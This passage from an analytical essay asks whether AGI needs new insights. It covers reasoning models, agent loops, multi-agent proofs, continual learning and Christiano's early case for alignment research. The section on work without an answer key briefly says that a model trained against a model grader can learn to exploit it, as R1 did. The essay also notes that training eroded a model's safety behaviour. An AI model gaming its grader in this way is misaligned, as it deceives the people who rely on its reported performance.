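People can accept all these facts and still disagree, because they apply different tests. A forecaster who sees accuracy rise from 15.6% to 77.9% may reasonably say that something fundamental changed, while an engineer who reads the code will see a familiar algorithm and a familiar model. Researchers split the same way over the word "paradigm". *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists search at the time of answering as part of a paradigm shift, but Genewein and colleagues count long reasoning as part of the current paradigm.

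The word "ability" causes a similar confusion. If RL raises a model's success rate on a task from 2% to 80%, a customer who asks a question once will say the model has gained a new ability, while a researcher who allows 1,024 attempts will say it had the ability all along. Neither is wrong about the model, but only the customer's standard measures whether it could do a job.

Reasoning models refute one common version of the argument, that developers would only have to make pretraining runs larger. That claim, which Christiano never made, was wrong about how the field would advance, even if larger runs could eventually have reached the same scores.

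## Did agents require a new insight?

A reasoning model produces an answer that someone else has to act on. An agent can act for itself because its developers put the model inside a program that carries out the model's instructions, shows it the results and lets it continue. Some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 came from agents, including one result that required thousands of agents working together. If AI needed a fundamentally new idea to get this far, agents are a likely place to find it.

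### Inside an agent

At each step, the model receives all the text so far, *hₜ*: the task, a list of available tools, and a record of what has happened. It writes an action *aₜ*, such as a request to open a file. The surrounding program performs the action and gets some output *oₜ*, such as the file's contents. It then adds both to the text,

*hₜ₊₁* = *hₜ* + *aₜ* + *oₜ*,

and runs the model again. The plus signs mean joining pieces of text end to end. The model's parameters normally stay the same throughout, so anything it finds out during the job exists only in the text.

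Suppose that an online shop's discount codes expire an hour early every winter, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix this:

1. The program gives the model the owner's complaint and a list of tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running commands.
2. The model requests a search for "expiry". The program runs it and adds the names of nine files to the text.
3. The model opens two of them and finds a line that subtracts an hour for British Summer Time all year round. It writes a short test with a January date and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
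4. The model corrects the line. Its own test now passes, but two older tests fail, because the shop's newsletter scheduler relied on the same faulty line.
5. The model corrects the scheduler, reruns every test, and writes the owner a summary. The summary contains no tool request, so the loop stops.

On a small job like this, the whole record fits in what the model can read at once. On a longer job it doesn't fit, so the program replaces old parts with a summary, and the agent keeps notes, such as "the scheduler uses the same date function", in a file it can reopen later.

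Some systems also run many copies of the model and divide the work among them. Anthropic's transcript *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows one copy of its model, Claude, working on a problem in number theory under instructions from a supervising copy. Over about three and a half hours, this sub-agent wrote 54 messages and made 53 tool calls. It did this advanced mathematics with the same simple loop used to fix the discount codes.

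### Which parts were known in 2016?

| Part | State of knowledge in November 2016 | In Christiano's recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows written instructions | Nobody had a general one | Partly: a large network, but no pretraining on text |
| Loop of acting and observing | The standard setting for RL | Yes |
| Tools | Programs had called other programs for decades | Not by name |
| Notes or other external memory | Working on a small scale | Yes |
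| Many copies dividing the work | A research field since the 1980s | No |

Division of labour is the oldest of the surprises in the table. In 1980, the computer scientist Reid Smith described a "contract net", in which one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the winner can split the task up and announce the pieces for bidding too. Researchers were also thinking about tools. Weeks after Christiano's post, OpenAI released Universe, software for training agents to use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

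Christiano's phrase about coupling a large network to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention describes agents well. He thought the network might reproduce fast human thinking and the added mechanisms might supply much of the rest. But the coupling turned out to be even simpler than the research of 2016 suggested. The external memory DeepMind built that October was a grid of numbers that its network had to learn to read and write by gradient descent. An agent's memory can be an ordinary text file, because the model has already learned to read and write from human text. An agent can also use any program that accepts and prints text as a tool without special training, though training helps.

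The missing ingredient in 2016 was therefore the pretrained language model, as it was for reasoning models. Once it existed, the other parts of an agent followed quickly. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. A competent programmer could have built a crude version of today's coding agents from that description.

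### Ordinary engineering around a model

On one reading, an agent is a trained model with useful software around it, and the improvement came from the model. GPT-2 would produce nonsense in the loop above, however good the tools were.

The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of how far agents have come. It tests them on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

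Loops, tools, notes and sub-agents all existed by October 2025, so better models probably account for most of this rise. Anthropic's own comparison also suggests this, since Claude Opus 5.5, another current Anthropic model, scored about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about the same. But developers also improve the surrounding software and train models specifically to use it, and a score for the whole agent can't separate these causes.

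The engineering reading also fits two definitions that predate these results. Shah and colleagues counted agents as part of the existing paradigm. Goertzel's definition also covers most agents, so he can't treat a successful agent as a different kind of system.

### Organisation as the missing advance

On a more ambitious reading, a group of agents can do what no single model could, however large. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Position*, a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference. They expect organised systems of specialised agents to overtake "monolithic scaling", the attempt to reach AGI by enlarging one model.

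Liao and colleagues start their mathematical argument from the observation that real tasks come in many kinds, each depending on only a few of the features in the data. Suppose that the data have *D* dimensions and the hardest kind of task involves only *d*. They estimate that, with *N* training examples, one general learner's error shrinks as *N*^(−1/*D*). A router that sends each problem to one of *K* specialists has an error of about *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*), if it chooses correctly. To halve the error, the general learner needs 2^*D* times as much data, and the specialists need 2^*d* times as much. If *D* is 20 and *d* is 4, the general learner needs about a million times as much data and the specialists need 16 times as much.

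This comparison is unfair to the single model because it assumes that the model can't exploit any structure in the data and has to cover all *D* dimensions. Even a very crude method, which copies the answer from the most similar past example, can exploit structure. If the examples lie on four-dimensional surfaces, they only have to cover those surfaces, and the method's error shrinks at about the same rate as the specialists' error. A large neural network can presumably exploit the structure too.

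Liao and colleagues also argue that one set of parameters must compromise between tasks that work best with different values. This is a problem for a small network, but a large one can recognise the task from its input and process each kind differently. Mixture-of-experts models do this explicitly inside a single network, and Liao and colleagues accept that such models use the same principle as their router.

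Their argument is better when agents pass work to one another. If a job takes 50 consecutive steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the job succeeds only 36% of the time. If another agent catches and repairs half of the errors, the figure rises to 61%. They derive a similar rule for general networks of agents, which is to put a critic or a vote after a long chain of work and before any critical decision, to stop errors from spreading. This is sensible advice that any experienced project manager would recognise.

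They also acknowledge that multi-agent systems often fail, and that adding agents can produce disorder instead of better results. They blame poor design and dismiss most current frameworks as "merely static pipeline decompositions based on human priors". If they are right, developers have yet to make most of the advance the paper describes. The paper proposes research more than it explains why agents improved.

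### Ten thousand agents

The best test case for organisation so far is the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

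OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search for a solution in unusual detail. On 1 September, OpenAI launched groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model. They could run code, search a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

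The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

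The organisation saved a great deal of time. A hundred agents working for 50 hours do 5,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent seven months. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do up to 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about a century. Even if a single agent could eventually have found the proof, it would have taken too long to be practical.

OpenAI did not compare its Navier–Stokes result with what one agent, or 10,000 copies of an older model, could do, so we don't know how much the result depended on using many agents. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks that extra agents mainly add speed. In the experiments he reviewed, the benefit on harder problems shrank very quickly as the number of agents grew. He also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments.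 If he is right, the Navier–Stokes result was mostly due to the new model. This fits OpenAI's account that it started the project partly because that model had shown a "step change in performance" in its tests.

The 10,000 agents ran on one model and differed because of their instructions and what they had read, so they also weren't the specialists of Liao and colleagues' theory. Staff made many of the decisions a research director would make, such as which problem to concentrate on and when to share results.

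Even if later experiments show that the organisation was essential, it would not obviously be a new idea about intelligence. Human organisations have always divided work, compared results and appointed people to check them, and Smith had described how programs might divide tasks decades earlier. Someone in 2016 could easily have suggested running thousands of copies of a capable model. Agents are therefore prosaic by the foreseeability test, with the same reservation about pretraining on text as for reasoning models.

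Safety researchers may have more reason to treat large groups of agents as new. Shah and colleagues set aside harms that arise from interactions between systems when no single system is at fault, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. A technique that makes one model trustworthy might not make 10,000 copies trustworthy together, so organising agents into large groups could change the alignment problem even if the idea is old.

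### What the laboratories left out

OpenAI disclosed almost everything about how the agents worked together but very little about the model. It gave the date training began, 28 August, but not the architecture, data or training method. During the search, staff replaced the model with a further-trained version. This may have been a routine update, but OpenAI did not say whether the extra training used anything the agents had discovered. If it did, the system was learning from its own work, which many sceptics consider a missing ingredient for general AI.

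The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same problem. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole conjecture.

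Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers, but their checks don't show how Anthropic built Claude. The August transcript also leaves out the sub-agent's private reasoning.

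Outsiders can therefore see that capability rose steeply, but not why. The cause could be more RL with published methods, better data, or an idea that only a few employees know. People who believe in prosaic AGI tend to assume the first two, and sceptics can always suspect the third.

Some indirect evidence counts against a single secret breakthrough. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University solved a version of the fluid problem without viscosity before OpenAI released its proof, and in November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. If one hidden idea produced such results, both companies probably had it. That is possible, because laboratories quickly hear about each other's work. OpenAI began its own search after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, and it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped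 to improve its models.

To settle whether these systems needed a new insight, a developer would have to disclose the model's architecture, what its training rewarded, the general sources of its data, and whether its parameters changed while it worked. The developer could disclose this only to independent auditors if it didn't want competitors to see it. Companies will sometimes publish part of this information, as Anthropic did in December when it released its pretraining history.

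A list of everything the developer used would not show which parts were necessary. Finding that out would take experiments. One useful experiment would compare the old model with the new one, running each as a single agent and as a large group, with the same total number of tokens in all four cases. If the new model succeeded alone, the organisation was convenient but not necessary. If the old model succeeded in a large group, the organisation accounts for much of the success. If only the new model in a large group succeeded, both the new model and the organisation were necessary. Auditors could then retrain a smaller version of the model without any unfamiliar technique and measure how much performance it lost, though some benefits might appear only at full size.

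Another developer can also settle the matter by matching the result with published methods, as DeepSeek did for reasoning models four months after OpenAI released o1. The verdict is secure for agents whose construction is public, but it remains provisional for the strongest agents of 2026, which proved these theorems, until someone does something similar for them.

### When the AI has the new ideas

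Building a system capable of deep new ideas doesn't necessarily require a deep new idea. Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced mathematicians. Whether an AGI is prosaic depends only on what its builders needed to know.

It is also too early to say how deep most of the new ideas are. According to Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), Alpöge's proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and he had written no conventional paper when he announced it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search himself, starting from an easier setting, and he says that Claude came up with a key idea near the end. An earlier AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, is better evidence because human experts have worked through it. A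 mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called its implications "staggering". The August sub-agent also showed some independence. After finding that the approach in its instructions led nowhere, it used the same mathematical object in a different way that nobody had suggested.

One sceptical argument is that systems built with known techniques can only rearrange what people have already written, so AGI must need something more. These proofs would refute that argument if known techniques produced the systems that found them, but outsiders can't confirm this without the same disclosure.

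AI could also supply the missing idea itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reacted to the proof by warning that the methods behind it should work for anything that can be reliably tested, including attempts to "make AI better at making AI". Suppose that in 2027 a team of AI agents invents a learning algorithm that no informed person in 2026 could have described, and a company uses it to build an AGI. That AGI isn't prosaic, because building it took a fundamentally new idea, even though no human had the idea. Yet someone who said in 2026 that known techniques were enough to get to AGI would have been indirectly right, because those techniques produced the agents that invented the algorithm.

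## What do researchers think is still missing?

Researchers disagree about whether the techniques behind the agents of 2026 are enough for AGI, and those who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Their reasons are more useful than their forecasts, because several of the gaps they name could be closed without fundamentally new ideas.

### Little or nothing

The strongest claim comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who told reporters at the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics chips, with other models helping to supervise the training, and Brockman didn't credit a new idea. But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "spiritual concept". Siegler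 (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. If AGI means a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, Brockman was premature, because Astra scored only about 21% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more careful case in a February 2026 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He didn't think AI was basically at AGI yet, but he thought existing methods "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three.

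He has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter little and that progress depends on a few inputs: computation, the amount, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and numerical stability. Pretraining and RL each supply such an objective. His main evidence is that RL now scales as pretraining did. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points.

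Amodei also expects broad training to produce abilities that nobody trained for, because he saw it happen with GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from web pages on many subjects and could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks RL is going through the same change, as developers move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other kinds of work. His one basic doubt, which he puts at about 5%, is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

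### A few more advances

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was five to ten years away and suspected that it would take one or two more breakthroughs as well as scaling. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in April 2026 he called AGI very likely within five years, and that two months later he said three to five. By October he was telling the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports.

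Hassabis named the remaining gaps in April. Models don't keep learning from experience, they lose track of long conversations, and they can solve a difficult mathematics problem and then fail at elementary logic. He repeatedly moved his predicted date for AGI closer after that, so he presumably expects ordinary research to close these gaps. He told the *Journal* that he saw hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. His predictions may also be partly meant to persuade, since 24matins reports that he admits to using a more urgent tone so that governments and economists take AGI seriously.

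Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks a deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100. He argued that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

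Sutskever believes some principle of machine learning explains why people generalise so well, and he said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the principle is fundamentally new or an old one that has been neglected.

### A different way of learning

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, regards language models as a dead end. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that would make one output better than another. In the Amodei interview, Patel paraphrased the objection as saying that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need a custom-built practice environment for each program. Amodei answered that these environments are meant to make the model generalise, and that nobody intends to cover every program.

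Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, thinks that text is the wrong material. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens come to perhaps 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has already seen more raw data than the model has read. LeCun concludes that AI should learn mostly from video and other sensory data. The obvious difficulty is that children who are born blind grow up to be just as intelligent. Bytes of vision are also highly repetitive, so the comparison probably overstates how much a child learns from them.

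François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. By this definition, a model that solves a problem after practising a million similar ones shows skill, but not necessarily intelligence. He works on systems in which neural networks guide a search for short programs that fit a few examples.

Steven Byrnes gives perhaps the strongest reason to think AGI needs a new insight. Humans invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to imitate, whereas a language model starts from the written record of those inventions. Byrnes infers that the brain runs a learning algorithm that researchers haven't found yet, and that AGI will come from something like it. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 weaken this argument a little, because they went beyond the written record. They don't refute it, because the models started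 with centuries of human mathematics.

Most of these alternatives are closer to Christiano's 2016 recipe than they sound. Sutton wants RL from direct experience, which was half of the recipe. LeCun's proposed systems are large neural networks that learn by gradient descent. If either is right, developers have spent years on a detour, but AGI could still be prosaic. Byrnes's alternative is the clearest exception because it depends on an undiscovered algorithm.

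### Why learning something new can erase something old

Researchers mention continual learning, or learning after release, more often than any other gap. A developer might try to add it by continuing to train the model on whatever it encounters. This causes a problem that can be shown with a straight line, *y = ax + b*.

Suppose the line *y* = *ax* + *b* has learned to give 3 at *x* = 1, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. Gradient descent now trains it to give 1 at *x* = 3, where it currently gives 7. Each correction changes *a* three times as much as *b*, because *a* is multiplied by *x*, which is 3. Training ends at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, which gives 1 at *x* = 3. But at *x* = 1, the line now gives 0.6 instead of the 3 it had learned.

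The line with *a* = −1 and *b* = 4 fits both facts, but gradient descent didn't find it because the new data didn't include the old point. A large network has far more parameters, but its skills share them in the same way, so a correction that helps one skill can damage others. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

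*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the remedies. Replay mixes old examples with new ones. With both points in the data, training finds the line that fits both. Other methods restrict the direction of each correction. If *a* and *b* may change only by equal and opposite amounts, the output at *x* = 1 stays the same, and training again arrives at *a* = −1 and *b* = 4.

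A third kind of remedy penalises changes to important parameters. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ*ᵢ* *Fᵢ*(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ**)²,

where θ*ᵢ** is the old value of parameter *i*, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Too small a λ lets the model forget, and too large a λ stops it learning anything new.

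All three remedies are harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the skills that need protecting. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues describe, training an aligned model on a sequence of new tasks eroded its safety behaviour as well as its general ability.

### What recent work has achieved

Models forget less when trained with RL than with ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose work Hou and colleagues discuss, found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers on the new task from its original answers. They measured this distance by KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the probability of each answer before training and *p* is its probability afterward.

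For example, a model might answer a new kind of question correctly in its own style 30% of the time and in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and get it wrong otherwise. RL rewards correct answers that the model already produces, so it mostly strengthens the first style. If the model comes to always answer correctly in that style, the divergence is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2. If a developer instead fine-tunes it on someone else's examples in the second style until it always answers correctly that way, the divergence is ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. Both versions answer the question correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original model and has probably forgotten more.

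Some of the measured forgetting is also less serious than it looks. One group of researchers found that fine-tuned models sometimes kept their old knowledge but stopped applying it, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

Other methods let the model change while people are using it. In test-time training, a model updates some of its parameters as it reads a long text, so the parameters store some of the information that would otherwise have to stay in the context. A related method has the model answer each new question many times and rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This needs no answer key, but it could reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently.

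Developers can avoid changing the model's parameters by storing what the agent learns outside the model. An agent called Voyager writes small programs while it explores, stores the ones that work, and reuses them later. Because each program is a separate file, a new one doesn't damage the others. But old notes and programs go out of date and crowd out useful ones. A summary can also leave out the reason for a decision, and an agent that later reads only the summary may undo a hard-won improvement. An agent that writes a mistaken conclusion into its notes may also build on it later.

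Amodei and Patel's main disagreements include whether all this is good enough. Amodei said he rarely heard complaints that coding agents don't know a company's code, because the agent reads the code before it starts. A million tokens of context can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a new employee must learn is already in the files. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he has found no way to teach a model the same things through feedback.

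Patel suggested that six months of such experience might take 10 or 100 million tokens of context. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem that requires training on longer texts and finding enough fast memory to serve them. Hou and colleagues are more doubtful, because models use information less reliably in some parts of a long context than in others. They think that notes, tools and longer contexts provide part of continual learning, but that people still make most of the improvements, for instance by editing an agent's rules after it makes a mistake. They consider the few agents that improve themselves this way still immature.

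Patel's example is a good standard for judging progress. An agent should start a job at the level of a new employee and, after six months, do it as well as a person who started at the same time, without its developers retraining it for that job. In February, Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

A solution to continual learning along any of these lines would extend known techniques. An informed person can already tell a programmer to keep training the model on its own experience, mix in old examples, and limit how much each update changes it. The same was true in 2016, since reinforcement learning systems could already learn while they acted. Genewein and colleagues likewise classify continual learning as an evolution of current methods. A solution would require a fundamentally new insight only if all the approaches now under study failed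 and one that nobody had described succeeded.

The effect could still be enormous. If thousands of copies of a model each learned a different job and could pool what they learned, one system would effectively learn every job. Pooling would create problems, because the copies' parameters would have changed in different directions and might contain clients' private information.

### Few examples, world models and interaction

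A closely related missing ability is learning from few examples. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day meets about 150 million words in 20 years. DeepSeek-V3 trained on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) relates this difference to how models store knowledge, suggesting that brains form compact abstractions while language models mostly store a huge number of special cases, each tied to its context.

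Amodei admits that this is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random numbers, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning. Once trained, a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context. If he is right, developers face the inefficiency only once, before release. But it remains a serious problem where examples are scarce, as they are in nearly every new job. A model that can't learn from a handful of corrections won't get much better at the job, even if it never forgets anything.

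A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, which lets a system compare plans before trying them. LeCun's method trains one network to turn a video frame into a list of numbers describing the scene, and another to predict the next frame's list from the current one and the action. It doesn't predict every pixel because most pixels, such as those showing moving leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant. If the first network produced the same list for every frame, the second network's predictions would be correct but useless, so training needs an extra rule to prevent that.

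In June 2025, LeCun's group at Meta showed that the approach works on a modest scale. After training on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings, their model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful physics from video, but it isn't evidence that language models lack world models, since they might form their own during training.

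Genewein and colleagues also list making robust decisions in interactive environments, where each choice affects what the system faces next. They write that current models still struggle with this, but the two studies they cite tested models from about 2024. Agents have improved so much since then that those results are weak evidence about today's models.

### Work without an answer key

RL works best where a program can check the result, such as a proof or code. Hou and colleagues point out that writing, consulting and long-term planning have no answer key, and neither does a research report. For such tasks, developers need a person or a model to grade the work. People are slow and expensive, and if a model does the grading, the model in training can learn to exploit it, as happened with R1.

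*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones. Amodei's remaining doubt is also about open-ended tasks, though he says that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on open-ended ones.

Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. This argument is separate from the one about AGI, because a company might take years to reorganise around a system with no missing capabilities, and a system with serious gaps can already be worth a lot of money.

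### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey on whether current methods are enough is in a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's (AAAI) presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of 475 respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The question did not define "current AI approaches", and the report came out about two months after DeepSeek explained how it trained R1. Many respondents may therefore have been thinking of larger pretraining runs, which no leading company now relies on alone.

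Matthew Barnett asked a broader question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In October 2024, 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95%. The mean was lower, 84.8%, because a minority thought a deep learning AGI much less likely.

The same person could give both of these seemingly contradictory answers. A researcher might think there is a 20% chance that scaling current approaches will produce the first AGI, a 75% chance that deep learning with some further advance will, and a 5% chance that something else will. She would then answer "unlikely" to AAAI and 95% to Metaculus. LeCun could plausibly give the same answers, because he rejects language models as the route to AGI but builds his alternatives from deep networks. Neither question covers whether AGI needs a fundamentally new insight, since the further advance could be anything from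 a better memory to a new theory of learning.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey, in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, at 2116. Different wordings of the same question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey dates from 2023, before the first reasoning models, so it is better evidence of how unstable such forecasts are than of what experts now believe.

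Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. They cited no survey for this, and Amodei and Brockman are prominent exceptions. But their claim is stronger than AAAI's finding in one respect, because the recipe Genewein and colleagues describe already includes RL, long reasoning, retrieval and tools. The claim is weak evidence against prosaic AGI, since every missing ingredient they name already has a large research community working on it.

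### Which gaps have closed?

Several confident claims about missing ingredients have already proved wrong. In January 2022, LeCun argued that no language model would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this.

LeCun's later argument about errors has also held up poorly. He argued that if each token has an independent chance *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at only 0.1%, answers of 8,793 tokens, the average length of R1's reasoning on one set of competition problems, would succeed about 0.015% of the time, but R1 solved 61.8% of the problems. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, which reasoning models learned to do.

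Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In 2024 he argued that larger language models wouldn't solve them, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, using a huge amount of computation, and Chollet acknowledged it as a real advance. He was right that larger pretraining runs weren't enough, but what they lacked was reinforcement learning on top of a language model, which arrived within months.

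The failed claims were mostly about what a model could do in one sitting on a single problem with a clear right answer. The remaining gaps involve longer stretches of work. The leading models still don't learn a job over months the way an employee does, they need far more examples than people do, and developers have no dependable way to train them on work that can't be checked automatically. The gaps in on-the-job learning and open-ended work matter most for AGI, because most jobs involve both. It is harder to tell whether world models are a gap, since nobody has shown that a language model can't form a good enough one by itself.

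Developers can already describe ways to address all of these gaps, so none yet requires a fundamentally new insight. The known methods look weakest for open-ended work. More experience won't help a model much if it can't distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, and researchers have no agreed way to train this ability when they can't check the answer.

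## Why did safety researchers plan around prosaic AGI?

Work that nobody can check worried safety researchers long before it became an obstacle for AI developers. An RL system gets better at whatever its reward measures, and in 2016 Christiano knew of no way to make the reward measure what people want. He argued that researchers should assume AGI would be prosaic and start on the problem at once, rather than wait until AGI was closer and its design was clearer.

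### The 2016 case

His argument has five premises:

1. Prosaic AGI has a reasonable chance of happening, above 10%. If it is possible, there is a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, so between 2026 and 2036.
2. Building a prosaic AGI won't by itself teach anyone how to align it.
3. Researchers can study the problem now almost as well as they could with the AGI in front of them.
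4. An hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later.
5. Much of the work will also apply to other kinds of AGI.

He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

Even a 10% chance of prosaic AGI could justify reorganising the field, because safety work would be about ten times as valuable if AGI came soon. The factor of ten was a rough guess based on diminishing returns. If AGI is decades away, many other people will have time to make the easy discoveries. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to prosaic AGI within 15 years and a 90% chance to some other kind of AGI later. If her work suits both cases equally well, the early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to its expected value and the later case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the early case accounts for slightly more than half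 of the total. If she gave it only a 3% chance, it would still account for about a quarter.

In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that the value of alignment work depends on how much of the future we lose by getting alignment wrong, and on how much extra effort would reduce that loss. Early effort would reduce it very little if developers were going to learn alignment anyway while building AGI, but he thought they wouldn't. Having the AGI to work with might make researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't give them the missing ideas. Programmers could already write down a candidate for AGI, but nobody could write down a candidate solution to alignment, because researchers needed some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

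Developers could respond by limiting what their systems may do. Christiano thought this would probably work for a while but would be precarious, because any company or country could gain an advantage by loosening its limits. If the systems were powerful enough, a few that did so might quickly overtake everyone else.

He also thought starting early would be useful if alignment turned out to be very easy or impossible. If it was easy, researchers would probably find a candidate solution quickly and could then move on. If it was impossible, as some people at MIRI suspected, strong evidence of this might persuade AI developers to take a different approach or to coordinate.

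### What does it cost not to know the details?

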